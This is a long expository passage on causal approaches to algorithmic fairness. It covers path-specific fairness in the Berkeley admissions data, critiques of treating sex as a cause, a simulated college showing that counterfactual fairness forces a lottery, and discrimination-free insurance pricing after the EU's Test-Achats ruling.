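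Suppose a university predicts how well applicants will do from their sex, department and interview mark. Prejudiced interviewers give women 10 points less than equally good men, and each interview point adds 0.5 to the prediction. The model also takes 2 points off the prediction for being a woman. If the effect of sex through department choice is fair, but the direct effect and the effect through interview marks are not, the unfair effect is −2 + 0.5 × (−10) = −7. Chiappa and Gillam's method would drop the direct penalty and raise women's interview marks by 10, so that one woman's mark goes from 60 to 70 and another's from 75 to 85. Both predictions rise by 7, so the second woman stays just as far ahead of the first.

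Under Nabi and Shpitser's method, the university would have to average over the interview marks, because they contain some of the unfair effect. The two women would then get the same prediction if they were otherwise alike. Chiappa and Gillam's correction is better for the woman with 75, as long as the figure of 10 points is right for her. It resembles the warping of the COMPAS and mortgage data, except that it does not change the effect through the department.

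Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) put the idea in terms of variables instead of paths. A resolving variable is one that the protected attribute influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A predictor shows unresolved discrimination if some path from the attribute to the predictor contains no resolving variable. If department choice is a resolving variable, the part of women's lower admission rate that results from their choice of department is acceptable, but a direct penalty for being a woman is not.

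This is simpler than judging every path, but it means accepting every effect that passes through a resolving variable. If a department printed a prospectus that discouraged women from applying, its effect would pass through department choice and count as resolved. To avoid this, the university would have to record who had seen the prospectus and judge that path separately.

### Who decides that department choice is fair

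Chiappa and Gillam treat it as obvious that the effect of sex through department choice "is not unfair". Bickel and colleagues were less comfortable with this effect. They cleared the admissions committees but wrote that women were "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that were more crowded, had less money and often led to worse jobs. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) concludes from this passage that one can still judge the outcome unfair because of what shaped women's choices.

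The six largest departments admitted 30.4% of the women and 44.5% of the men. If the path from gender through department to admission is fair, and women's applications are to succeed at the men's rate in each department, the women's overall rate would fall only slightly, to 30.2%. If that path is unfair, full PA-neutrality with men as the standard would raise the women's rate to 44.5%. The judgment about whether the path is fair therefore affects the result far more than the method of estimation does. A simulated college gives a better picture of who would gain and lose under each rule.

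The path could be considered fair because applicants choose their departments, and men and women who apply to English face the same competition. If the English department raised every woman's chances to make up for the crowding, it would treat men and women differently even though they had made the same choice. The committee also has no control over what girls learn at school.

But the university as a whole controls more than its committees do, including how many places each department has. If it had cut the budgets of departments that were popular with women, the graph would still have the same arrows from sex to department and from department to admission. Women may also have avoided some departments because of how the staff there treated female students, in which case their "choice" resulted from discrimination by the same university. The single arrow from sex to department covers personal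 interest, school mathematics, hostile prospectuses and bad reputations, and someone could reasonably excuse the first but none of the others.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the mediator was a high-school diploma, which a company required for its better-paid jobs and which fewer Black workers than white workers had. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the diploma was related to doing the job. On this approach, whoever chooses to rely on a mediator must justify the effect that runs through it. At Berkeley, the university would have to explain why English had so few places for its applicants, rather than the English committee having to explain why it rejected so many women.

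Each possible cause of the disparity seems best taken up with whoever can change it. Admissions committees are responsible for the direct effect of sex on their decisions, the university for places and prospectuses, and schools for mathematics teaching. Bickel and colleagues found that, across 83 programmes, departments requiring more mathematics tended to be easier to enter, with a correlation of 0.38, so girls who dropped the subject lost access to the departments with the highest admission rates. They wanted the university to press schools to prepare girls and boys equally, which adjusting an admission score would not have done.

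Someone building a prediction model can't wait for all this and has to treat the path as fair or unfair now. They should at least report the results under both assumptions, so that people outside the project can see how the choice affects them.

### Whether sex is a cause at all

In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) object to the causal graph itself, specifically to modularity, the assumption that each arrow is a separate mechanism that one could change without affecting the others. Every calculation of a direct effect relies on this assumption, since the calculation changes how committees respond to sex while keeping women's choice of department the same.

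Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity, when applied to sex, implies two claims about the world. The first is that each person has a trait, sex on its own, which then causes social facts such as what people study. The second is that someone could change these social facts at will and the trait would still mean what sex means now. They reject both claims. In their view, many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status, rather than caused by it.

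In chess, a player is in checkmate when their king is under attack and they have no legal way out. Having no way out is part of what checkmate is, not a result of it, so it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the position were still checkmate but the player had a way out. Similarly, if part of being a woman in 1973 was being expected to prefer English to engineering, it may be confused to ask how Berkeley would have treated women if no one had such expectations of them.

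The point is also moral. Turning someone away for having size 8 feet would be silly, but it would not be discrimination in the sense that troubles people about sex or race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that sex discrimination is a distinct wrong because of the social meaning of sex, and that a graph that isolates the trait from this meaning leaves out what made the act wrong. They propose diagrams of what makes up a social group instead of diagrams of what it causes. People would then debate whether a practice wrongfully acts on that social meaning.

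On this view, the line between direct and mediated effects is much less clear than the formulas imply. If being steered towards crowded subjects is part of women's social position, then a university that gives those subjects few places may be acting on sex itself, with no separate mediator to justify the difference in admissions. This is a problem for path-specific fairness and also for PA-neutrality, which requires identifying which facts about a person are effects of the attribute before they can be removed.

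The objection is strongest against the idea of one well-defined "effect of being a woman", and weaker against specific claims that one thing influenced a later one. Teachers' expectations of a girl of 12 can influence which department she applies to at 22, even if those expectations are also part of what it is to be a girl in that society. About a third of the applicants to English were men, so applying to English was plainly not what made someone a woman. The objection also doesn't change the fact that department A admitted 82% of the women who applied and 62% of the men, or that women mostly applied elsewhere.

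### Studying the perceived attribute

A common reply is to study how decision-makers respond to the attribute they perceive, instead of how the attribute affects the people who have it. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers fictitious CVs under names that suggested a white or a Black applicant and compared the callbacks. A researcher at Berkeley could have sent admissions committees identical applications under men's and women's names. This would not have required imagining a woman with a man's life, and because the researcher would have chosen the department, hidden causes of department choice could not have distorted the comparison.

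*Bounds for causal mediation effects* describes a formal version of this idea. Some researchers assume that an exposure has two components that could be changed separately, one that affects the outcome directly and one that acts only through the mediator. For Berkeley, these might be the sex a committee reads on the form and the sex the applicant was raised as. Unlike natural effects, the effects of these components don't require assumptions that combine incompatible situations.

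Hu holds that her objection applies to such experiments too. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) reports that she uses the CV study as an example, arguing that switching race while holding an applicant's qualifications constant is incoherent. The same line on a CV may mean different things under different names. A committee in 1973 might have seen a physics degree as routine for a man and as a sign of unusual determination in a woman. But a difference in callbacks between identical CVs still shows that employers reacted to the names, and a rejected applicant could use that as evidence without first settling what race is.

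The greater limitation for PA-neutrality is that the experiment measures only how committees react, not how sex affected an applicant's schooling or choice of department. This reply is therefore enough for someone who wants to ban only direct discrimination, but not for someone who also wants to remove the mediated effects.

### Changing only the mediators

Another reply is to leave the attribute alone and change only what it influences, as Bothmann and colleagues do when they warp data. At Berkeley, this means asking what would happen if women's applications were spread over departments A and F as men's were. This doesn't require knowing which department a particular woman would have chosen as a man, because each woman can be assigned a department drawn at random from the men's distribution. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) uses such effects,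 called interventional effects. They keep a clear meaning even when the attribute influences an unmeasured common cause of the mediator and the outcome, as mathematics might be here. However, the direct and indirect parts no longer add up to the total effect.

This replaces the puzzle about sex with a policy question, such as what better advice in schools might achieve. If women had applied to departments A and F in the same proportions as men, and each department had kept its admission rate for women, 58.9% of the women would have got in instead of 25.2%.

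However, the departments might not have kept those rates. Bickel and colleagues report that where committees favoured women, they mostly seem to have been trying to make up for a long-standing shortage of women in their fields, which is a case of PA-focus. If department A was one of these, its preference depended on women being scarce. In the imagined case, it would have had about 309 women applicants instead of 108, raising their share of applicants from 12% to 27%. The committee might then have seen no reason to favour them. In that case, changing the arrow from sex to department would also have changed the arrow from sex to admission, which modularity rules out. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection therefore has force even if we accept that sex is a cause.

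Full PA-neutrality with men as the standard avoids this problem because it uses only the men's admission rates. But those rates depend on how many people compete for the places. Department A would have needed about 704 places to admit 62% of its larger pool of applicants, and it admitted 601 people in 1973.

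## A simulated college: who loses when effects are removed

Berkeley's records show who applied and who got in, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so they can't show who would have gained or lost if the university had removed the effects of sex. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) simulated a college for which they could calculate this. They conclude that rules meant to remove the effects of race can leave a college with fewer graduates and fewer students from the disadvantaged group.

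### How the college works

The college has 100,000 applicants and places for half of them. It wants to admit more applicants from a target group, which makes up a third of the pool and has had fewer educational opportunities. Opportunities affect how well prepared applicants are, and both opportunities and preparation affect admissions test scores. The college sees only each applicant's race and test score.

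In the equations, "target" is 1 for members of the target group and 0 for everyone else. Each "noise" is a separate random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

opportunity = 1 − target + noise

preparation = opportunity + noise

score = 50 + 4 × opportunity + 4 × preparation + opportunity × preparation + 7 × noise

The average score is 51 in the target group and 60 among the other applicants. Preparation also affects who graduates. An applicant whose preparation is 0, the average in the target group, has a 50% chance of graduating if the college admits them. If it rejects them, they may go to another college, and their chance of graduating is 38%.

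The college values both graduates and diversity, so the value of admitting an applicant is

value = chance of graduating if admitted + λ × target

With λ = 1/4, the college would give up one graduate to admit four more members of the target group. Members of the admissions committee may disagree about λ, but none of them sets it below zero.

### Pareto dominance

A policy is Pareto dominated if the college could choose another one, within the same number of places, that at least one committee member likes more and none likes less. It is strongly Pareto dominated if every member prefers the other policy. The policies that are not dominated make up the Pareto frontier. Committee members can reasonably disagree about which policy on the frontier to choose, but none has a reason to choose one off it.

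Every policy on the frontier has a cut-off for each group. If the college rejected one applicant and admitted a less promising one of the same race, swapping the two would give it more graduates without reducing diversity. The frontier policies therefore keep the order of applicants within each group, a property Rosenblatt and Witter also want from a fair method.

Under the version of counterfactual fairness that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, a college must admit the same share of applicants with a given race and score as it would if their race were different. In the simulated college, the only policy that meets this requirement and fills the places is a lottery that gives every applicant a 50% chance, whatever their score. The table compares the lottery with two policies on the frontier, using approximate figures calculated from the published equations.

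| Policy | Admitted from target group | Admitted from other group | Graduates among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 16,700 | 33,300 | 31,000 |
| Top half of each group by score | 16,700 | 33,300 | 38,500 |
| Best chances of graduating (λ = 0) | 9,000 | 41,000 | 39,500 |

Admitting the top half of each group gives the college the same diversity as the lottery and about 7,500 more graduates. The college could move a few more places to the target group and have both more diversity and far more graduates than under the lottery, so the lottery is strongly dominated. Able members of the target group are among those who lose from the lottery. About 11,000 members of the group would graduate from the college under the top-half policy, but only 8,300 under the lottery.

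Path-specific fairness forbids the influence of race only along certain causal paths, but the college still has to hold a lottery under it. This is true even if the college may keep the effect of race through preparation and has to remove only the effect that runs directly from opportunity to the test score.

Other causal definitions of fairness do better than the lottery but still fall short of the frontier. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, look at the effects of the decision instead of the effects of race. Applied to the college, their definition requires equal admission rates across races among applicants who share both the outcome they would have if admitted and the outcome they would have if rejected. For example, among applicants who would graduate only if admitted, the college would have to admit the same share of each race.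 Nilforoshan and colleagues found that the best policy meeting this definition was also strongly dominated.

They also prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, dominance is the normal case. A college with two groups sets two cut-offs, but once it sets one, the number of places determines the other. Most of the fairness definitions impose more conditions than the cut-offs can satisfy, except by a coincidence that would not survive a slight change in the pool of applicants.

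*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) extends the criticism to fairness definitions that don't involve causes. It also repeats the simulation with a million applicants and places for only a quarter of them. The causally fair policies again fall short of the frontier.

### Why everyone must have the same chance

The argument for the lottery starts from the applicant with the best chance of admission.

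1. The college sees only race and score, so applicants who match on both have the same chance of admission.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires this chance to equal the average chance that the same people would have had as members of the other group.
3. Suppose that the highest chance anyone has is 80%, and that it belongs to applicants outside the target group who scored 90.
4. If these applicants had belonged to the target group, they would have had a range of scores. Suppose that every score found in the target group has at least some probability of being among them. The chances that go with those scores must average 80%.
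5. None of those chances can be above 80%, because that is the highest anyone has. Numbers that never exceed 80% can average 80% only if all of them are exactly 80%. So everyone in the target group has an 80% chance.
6. Take any other applicant outside the target group, even the one with the lowest score. As a member of the target group he would have had some score, and everyone there has an 80% chance. His own chance must therefore be 80% as well.

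The college has places for only half of its applicants, so the chance they share has to be 50%.

The argument depends on the condition in step 4, and it also assumes that the college uses no feature that race does not affect. If the college recorded age, and race did not affect it, the policy could favour 18-year-olds over 30-year-olds. Among people of the same age, it would still have to ignore test scores. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard this as an unintended result of the mathematics, since hardly anyone who wants to remove the effects of race also wants to admit students by age alone.

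The condition in step 4 is stronger than necessary. In an appendix, Nilforoshan and colleagues show that people must have the same chance if a chain of possible scores links them. Suppose that a score of 70 outside the target group could correspond to 60 or 61 inside it, and that 61 inside could correspond to 70 or 71 outside. Then applicants with 70 and 71 need the same chance. If every score overlaps with its neighbours like this, chains connect all the scores on the scale, even though each applicant's score could have differed only slightly.

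### The exception, and how close the college is to it

The lottery is unnecessary if race shifts every score by the same amount. If belonging to the target group always lowered a score by exactly 9 points, a 70 outside the group would always correspond to a 61 inside it. The college could set its cut-off at 60 for the other group and 51 for the target group, and no applicant's result would depend on race. Kusner and colleagues discuss a score of this kind, made up of a fixed effect of the attribute and a personal error term that can be calculated from the person's group and score. Nilforoshan and colleagues think real cases like this are rare, because race probably affects people's test scores in different ways.

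Their own college comes very close to the exception, though. In its equations, being in the target group lowers an applicant's score by 9 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. The scores the same person would get in the two groups have a correlation of about 0.99. Under the top-half policy, only about 3% of applicants would get a different decision if their race were different. The lottery reduces this to zero, but only by ignoring everyone's score.

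Corbett-Davies and colleagues say the spirit of their criticism also applies to approximate versions of the fairness definitions. In this example, however, a rule that allowed a small overall share of changed decisions would permit the top-half policy, which is on the frontier. The lottery therefore results more from requiring exact equality than from trying to remove the effects of race.

### Does the argument apply to PA-neutrality?

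Nilforoshan and colleagues do not discuss warping or PA-neutrality, so this comparison is not theirs. Rank-preserving warping gives each member of the target group the score at the same rank in the other group. Each score then has exactly one counterpart, as it does under a constant shift, although the shift can vary in size along the scale. No chains form, and the college does not need a lottery. If it admits everyone whose warped score is above a single cut-off, it admits the top half of each group.

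Full PA-neutrality is therefore not dominated when this college uses warping by rank. A committee with a λ of about 0.2 would choose the same policy for the sake of diversity. The general proof does not cover warping by rank, because it assumes that a person's prospects in one group do not determine their prospects in the other.

The college avoids the lottery only by assuming that people would keep their rank if their race were different, and no data can confirm this. If the correlation between a person's scores in the two groups were 0.5 instead of 0.99, changing applicants' race would change the decision for about a third of them under the top-half policy.

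PA-neutrality also has a different aim, to estimate each applicant's merit in the FiND world, and an uncertain estimate can still distinguish between applicants. If a target-group score of 61 could correspond to anything from 67 to 73 in that world, the college can average the chances of graduating for those scores. The average will be higher than for someone who scored 40. Such estimates may not be exactly counterfactually fair, because the averages need not match in both directions. So Leininger and colleagues' result that predictions in the FiND world are counterfactually fair requires the college to know each person's score in that world or to fix it by an assumption about ranks.

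Both the top-half policy and warping use each applicant's race, which is now a serious obstacle in the United States. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that the Supreme Court's decision in *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023) barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions. Colleges may still consider what applicants write about how race affected their lives, and may aim for economic or geographic diversity.

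### Which graduates count

The college has more graduates under the top-half policy partly because it counts only its own students. In the model, rejected applicants can graduate elsewhere, and admission raises an applicant's chance of graduating by at most about 12 percentage points. Counting degrees from any college, about 57,300 of the 100,000 applicants would graduate under the lottery and about 56,900 under the top-half policy. The lottery produces slightly more graduates because the top-half policy gives many places to people who would probably have graduated anyway.

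When degrees from any college are counted, the difference between 11,000 and 8,300 graduates in the target group almost disappears: the top-half policy adds only about 80, out of roughly 15,000. The claim that causal fairness harms the people it was meant to protect is therefore much weaker in this example than it looks from the college's own figures.

A committee that wanted more people to get degrees could still do better than the lottery by admitting the applicants for whom a place makes the most difference, who are mostly neither the best nor the worst prepared. The proof of dominance still applies, because it does not require the value of admitting someone to be their chance of graduating. But the policy that beats the lottery would then no longer produce the best-prepared class.

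### Judging by consequences

Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude that a college should decide which results it wants and choose the policy that best achieves them. If it wants diversity, it should give diversity a value instead of hoping a fairness rule will produce it. They also point to cases where leaving out an attribute harms people who have it. On the COMPAS risk scale, about 55% of women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with 65% of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5, so a court that detains everyone above a given score holds women to a stricter standard. Warping women's records to the men's level would make this worse by raising women's predicted risk further.

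One can reply that a college owes fairness to each applicant, and that totals don't measure this. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness* describes the dominating policies as ones that "every stakeholder" with suitable preferences would favour, but these stakeholders are decision-makers who care about graduates and diversity. Applicants have other interests. Someone with a very low score has a 50% chance under the lottery and none under the top-half policy, and is unlikely to agree that the lottery is worse. Producing more graduates also doesn't address an applicant's complaint that the effects of her race cost her a place. The philosophical poster *Fairness and Machine Fairness* links measures of fairness to different egalitarian standards, which justify using those measures in different contexts. On this view, a college would need an argument for making total outcomes its standard.

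This reply is a sound objection to using Pareto dominance as a test of fairness, but it does not make the lottery fair. The lottery treats applicants who differ in relevant ways as if they were the same, as does the lender that predicts the same risk for everyone. A well-prepared member of the target group can complain of this on her own behalf.

The top-half policy resolves her complaint, and the objection from consequences is much weaker against it. Compared with choosing the applicants most likely to graduate, it reduces the number of graduates by about 1,000, from 39,500, and nearly doubles the number of students from the target group. If its assumption about ranks is roughly right, it also removes most of the influence of race on individual decisions.

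Silva, defending counterfactual fairness against other critics, separates predictions from decisions. A college could first make fair predictions and then pursue other aims, such as a minimum intake from poorer backgrounds. This lets the college consider consequences, but it does not by itself avoid the lottery result. The same six steps apply to a prediction calculated from race and score, so that prediction would have to be the same for everyone.

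Silva takes more seriously the worry that admission may not benefit a student who still faces the same disadvantages at college. In the simulation, about 66% of the target-group students admitted under the top-half policy would graduate, compared with 83% of the others. Silva's concern is that students who fail lose time and money. The simulation can't show this harm because admission never lowers anyone's chance of graduating in the model. He suggests that institutions should carry more of the risk of failure, for example by letting struggling students transfer quickly to a programme that suits them better.

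## Insurance premiums without sex

Insurers in the European Union have had to set premiums without regard to sex since 21 December 2012. The rule comes from the EU Court of Justice's decision of 1 March 2011 in Test-Achats, a case brought by the Belgian consumer association of that name. A 2004 directive already required equal premiums for men and women, but it let member states permit differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), every member state permitted such differences for at least one type of insurance. The Court declared the exception invalid because it had no time limit and so could have delayed equal treatment indefinitely.

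*Statistics as a basis for discrimination in the insurance business* (Lima Rego, 2014) describes the ruling as a sharp turn away from the traditional view that insurers may use almost any criterion that actuarial science supports. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, did not dispute the statistics. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that she objected to sex as "a kind of substitute criterion for other distinguishing features", such as how much sport people do. On this reasoning, an insurer that wants to take such habits into account should ask about them.

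The Commission's guidelines allow insurers to keep using factors that correlate with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but it may not base the premium on the driver's height or weight. The guidelines include no method for separating what a factor itself contributes to the predicted risk from what it contributes as a proxy for sex.

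### Premiums after the ban

The trade association Insurance Europe publicised a forecast that women would pay at least 30% more for term life insurance, which pays out if the customer dies within a set period. According to HM Treasury's *The Use of Gender in Pricing Insurance Policies* (2019), the British government expected car insurance premiums to rise by up to 25% for young women and fall by 10% for men.

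The rise for young women was smaller, at least at first. Gil-Bazo (2016), in *Did Europe increase the price of insurance for women?*, cites a study by the comparison site GoCompare of 7 million quotes from November 2012 to November 2013. Women's car premiums fell by £59 on average and rose only for women aged 17 to 20, by £9. But the average fall for both sexes together was £146, so men's premiums apparently fell by much more, and the ban may still have moved some of the cost from men to women.

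The gap between men's and women's car insurance premiums did not close in the long run. In October 2012, two months before the ban, British men paid £536 on average and women £425, a gap of £111, according to Claims Journal's *Female Drivers in the UK Still Benefit From Lower Car Insurance Premiums* (2012). youTalk-insurance's *Research shows women are really 'better' drivers than men* (2018) gives gaps of £121 in December 2011 and £120 in July 2017. In September 2026, men paid £764 and women £628, a gap of £136, according to *Has car insurance gone up?* (2026) by the comparison site Confused.com. Women paid 79% of what men paid in 2012 and 82% in 2026, a small change, though the samples differ.

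An average over all ages can hide the ban's effect. Before the ban, insurers often charged young women less than similar young men and older women more than similar older men, and these differences partly cancel out in the average. The Treasury also thinks that one cannot tell from final prices whether the ban worked, because insurers have since found new ways to measure risk. One is telematics, in which a device in the car or an app records how the customer drives.

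Confused.com's *Car insurance price index* (2026) attributes the remaining gap to driving and claims history, mileage, occupation and the type of car. Some of these factors may now act as proxies for sex. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that a price index from the motoring organisation AA suggested insurers were giving occupation and other factors more weight after the ban. The rating agency Fitch replied that occupation is a valid factor because it indicates a person's driving habits and lifestyle. Both could be right, since knowing that someone is a builder may tell an insurer that the person drives long distances to work and is probably a man.

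### Averaging the attribute out

To separate the two, an insurer needs a price in which each permitted factor has only its own weight. It can calculate one in two steps. It first fits a model of expected claims to the records of past customers, with sex included, so that occupation and engine size do not have to stand in for it. It then works out what a customer would pay as a man and as a woman, and charges everyone with the same permitted factors the average, weighted by the shares of men and women among its customers:

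h(x) = Σ over a of E[Y | x, a] × P(a)

Here x stands for the permitted factors, a for the protected attribute and Y for the target, such as the cost of claims. E[Y | x, a] is the average of Y among people with those factors and that attribute, and P(a) is the share of all customers with that attribute.

For the invented lender, this gives a predicted risk of 0.125, plus 0.10 for residents of the poorly served district. This is the policy that removed direct and proxy effects but left the mediated gap of 0.04.

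Deleting the attribute also produces an average, but one with different weights:

E[Y | x] = Σ over a of E[Y | x, a] × P(a | x)

P(a | x) is the share of people with the attribute among those with the same permitted factors. In the district, 75% of applicants belong to group 1, so the prediction is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.2375. Averaging the attribute out uses the overall share, 50%, for every applicant and gives 0.225. This removes the proxy effect, which comes from using the district to estimate the applicant's group.

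The formula also has a causal reading. Group membership affects both where people live and whether they default, so it confounds the comparison between residents and non-residents. Averaging over the group corrects for this. The remaining weight of 0.10 is then the actual effect of living in the district, unless an unrecorded confounder, such as age, distorts it.

### From unemployment offices to courts and insurers

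The method goes back to Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), which illustrates it with data from the US Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services system. US states use this system to predict which unemployed people will use up their benefits and refer them to job-search assistance. The states may not base the prediction on race, sex or age. Pope and Sydnor proposed keeping suspicious variables, such as zip code, and averaging out the prohibited ones. They found that this removes proxy effects without the loss of accuracy caused by banning the suspicious variables as well.

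For the lender, a model with only the group deleted captures 87% of the variation in applicants' true risk, and the averaged model captures 84%. A model that also leaves out the district captures none of it, because it gives everyone the same prediction. The averaged model's small loss of accuracy compared with deletion is unavoidable, since deletion gets some of its accuracy from inferring applicants' group.

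Unemployment offices, however, give help to people who are predicted to stay out of work for a long time. If discrimination by employers keeps one group out of work for longer, averaging out group membership lowers the predictions for that group, and its members may miss out on a place on a course. The same problem arises with the lender's free advice to struggling borrowers.

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applied the idea to pretrial detention decisions in New York City's courts and proposed two algorithms. The first follows Pope and Sydnor in including race when estimating the weights and then giving every defendant the average value for race. The second estimates the weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. For the lender, the second algorithm would predict 0.10 outside the district and 0.20 inside it, each 0.025 lower than the first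 algorithm's prediction. The two algorithms would give different gaps between predictions inside and outside the district if belonging to group 1 added more risk inside it than outside.

Yang and Dobbie found that nearly all commonly used algorithms in the New York data included variables correlated with race and had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants. Both of their own algorithms substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained. The comparison isolates the gain from removing proxy effects, but it leaves in place any effect of race on factors such as a defendant's earlier arrests.

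Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich brought the method to insurance as discrimination-free pricing. They distinguish three prices, and *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) repeats their definitions. The best-estimate price uses all the information, including the protected attribute. The unawareness price leaves that attribute out, and the discrimination-free price averages the best-estimate price over the attribute's possible values.

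Later work justified the average causally or applied it to other models. Grabowicz and colleagues, who described the clerk and the zip codes, derive the same average from what a model would predict if the protected attribute were assigned at random. In *CAFP*, Arévalo and Oliva (2026) average an existing model's predictions over both values of the attribute with equal weights, which requires no retraining. They tested this on three types of model and three datasets, including COMPAS and the German credit records. The gap in favourable predictions between groups fell by up to 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

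Arévalo and Oliva prove that their method achieves demographic parity under assumptions they call mild, but the assumptions can't be mild for data like these, since most of the gap remained even in the best case. Averaging equalises the groups only if the permitted features are much the same in both. Their working definition of counterfactual fairness also ignores the attribute's effects on the rest of a person's record, because it changes only the attribute.

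### A test with a German insurer's prices

Aseervatham, Lex and Spindler (2014), in *How do unisex rating regulations affect gender differences in insurance premiums?*, compared deletion with averaging on about 37,700 car liability policies that a German insurer had in 2011, before the ban. They first tried to predict accidents, but there were too few to estimate the effect of most factors, so they reconstructed the insurer's prices instead, assuming that these reflected real risks. Their results show what would happen if this insurer dropped sex from its formula, but not what insurers did after 2012.

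Women aged 21 to 25 paid €129 a year less than comparable men. From 26 to 65 the difference was small, and at 71 to 75 women paid €37 more. Deleting sex from the formula lowered its correlation with the insurer's actual prices only slightly, from 0.838 to 0.836.

For most ages, deletion and averaging gave nearly identical premiums. The premiums differed for the youngest and oldest drivers, most of all for young women, who would pay noticeably less under deletion than under averaging. So if insurers simply deleted sex as a factor, young women would keep part of their old discount through the remaining factors.

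The proxy effect was small at most ages because the permitted factors were only weakly correlated with sex. When effects add up, as they do for the lender, the share of the direct gap that remains after deletion equals the share of the variation in the attribute that the permitted factors explain. For a single factor, this is the square of its correlation with the attribute. The lender's correlation between group and district is about 0.41, so one sixth of the direct effect of 0.05 remains, or about 0.008. That is the difference between the lender's gap after deletion, 0.048, and its gap after averaging, 0.04. In the German data, the strongest correlation Aseervatham and colleagues mention is 0.31, between sex and engine power among drivers aged 21 to 25, so engine power alone could restore only about a tenth of the direct gap.

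Richer data could change this. In a simulation by Aseervatham and colleagues, deleting sex as a factor left about 30% of the direct gap when a permitted factor had a correlation of 0.6 with sex. An insurer whose records explained 80% of the variation in sex would restore 80% of the gap without asking for anyone's sex. But telematics records also measure driving directly. If young men cost more because they speed, recording speed leaves a smaller direct effect of sex for other factors to pick up.

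In *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, Prince and Schwarcz (2020) argue that artificial intelligence with access to large datasets will inevitably use proxies for a prohibited trait when the trait predicts the outcome and no permitted data capture the same information. They imagine a life insurer that uses a model to set premiums and charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership predicts claims because it indicates genetic risk, and it would probably no longer predict them in a model that included genetic risk. They warn that banning the obvious proxies does little because the model will use less obvious ones.

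### Which factor took over

The same reasoning can be used to test for proxies. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends putting the protected attribute back into the model and checking whether the other factors' weights change. For the lender, the district's weight would fall from 0.121 to 0.10. The paper suggests insurers could use the test to satisfy New York's financial regulator, which requires them to show that the characteristics they use do not unlawfully serve as proxies for protected classes.

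In the German regressions, deleting sex raised the amount that each kilowatt of engine power added to the premium from €0.29 to €0.31, and lowered the amount that every thousand kilometres of annual mileage added from €6.64 to €6.60. So neither engine power nor mileage picked up much of the effect of sex in the basic version of the model.

Age seems to have taken over more of the effect of sex. Women held 35% of all policies, but about 62% of those for ages 21 to 25. A formula without sex therefore gives everyone of that age, including men, part of the discount that young women used to get.

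This also affects the study's averaged premiums, because Aseervatham and colleagues weight them by the share of women in each age group. For drivers aged 21 to 25, this weighting lowers the premium by about €80 from what a comparable man used to pay (0.62 × €129). Weighting by the share of women among all customers, as in the formula for h(x), would lower it by only about €45. The study's weights make premiums cover costs within each age group, but they also make age a proxy for sex, which the method was supposed to prevent. With the overall weights, young women would pay about €35 more, and the difference between deletion and averaging would be larger than the study reports.

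In a logistic regression, adding any strong predictor changes the weights of the other factors, even if it is unrelated to them, so a shift in the weights is not always evidence of a proxy. An insurer that uses such a model should instead compare predictions, such as how much an average applicant's predicted risk rises with engine power in each version of the model.

### Collecting sex in order to ignore it

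Averaging requires the insurer to know the sex of its past customers, but not of a new applicant. Aseervatham and colleagues call this ironic, because lawmakers would have to make sure insurers kept asking about sex in order to guarantee prices that don't depend on it.

According to the European Commission, EU law still allows insurers to collect and store information on sex and use it in aggregate calculations, as long as individual premiums do not differ as a result. A premium averaged across the sexes meets that condition because a man and a woman with the same permitted factors pay the same amount.

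Other attributes are harder to collect. EU data protection law allows firms to process data on ethnicity or religion only on limited grounds. In the United States, federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about race or sex except for mortgages. Without data on race or sex, a lender can delete the attribute from its model but can't average it out or measure the proxy effect that remains. The rules still allow the lender to use the attribute's proxies.

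A US court that used one of Yang and Dobbie's algorithms would face a different objection. Judges may hold that a model uses race if its weights were estimated with data on race, and the US Constitution permits the government to use race only in narrow circumstances. Yang and Dobbie think such a ruling would be mistaken and call for rethinking the law. In their view, the algorithms that leave race out are the ones that violate the principle of equal treatment, because race affects their predictions through correlated variables. They seem right about the effect on defendants, since a defendant's own race makes no difference to an averaged prediction. But someone may also object to the state recording people's race at all, even if doing so improves predictions.

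An insurer can reduce the amount of data it needs by using the multi-task network, a neural network that learns both from customers whose protected attributes are known and from those whose attributes are missing. It would then be enough for some customers to volunteer the information, though they might not be typical of the rest. Prince and Schwarcz instead suggest that the law could require firms to collect and disclose data on protected classes.

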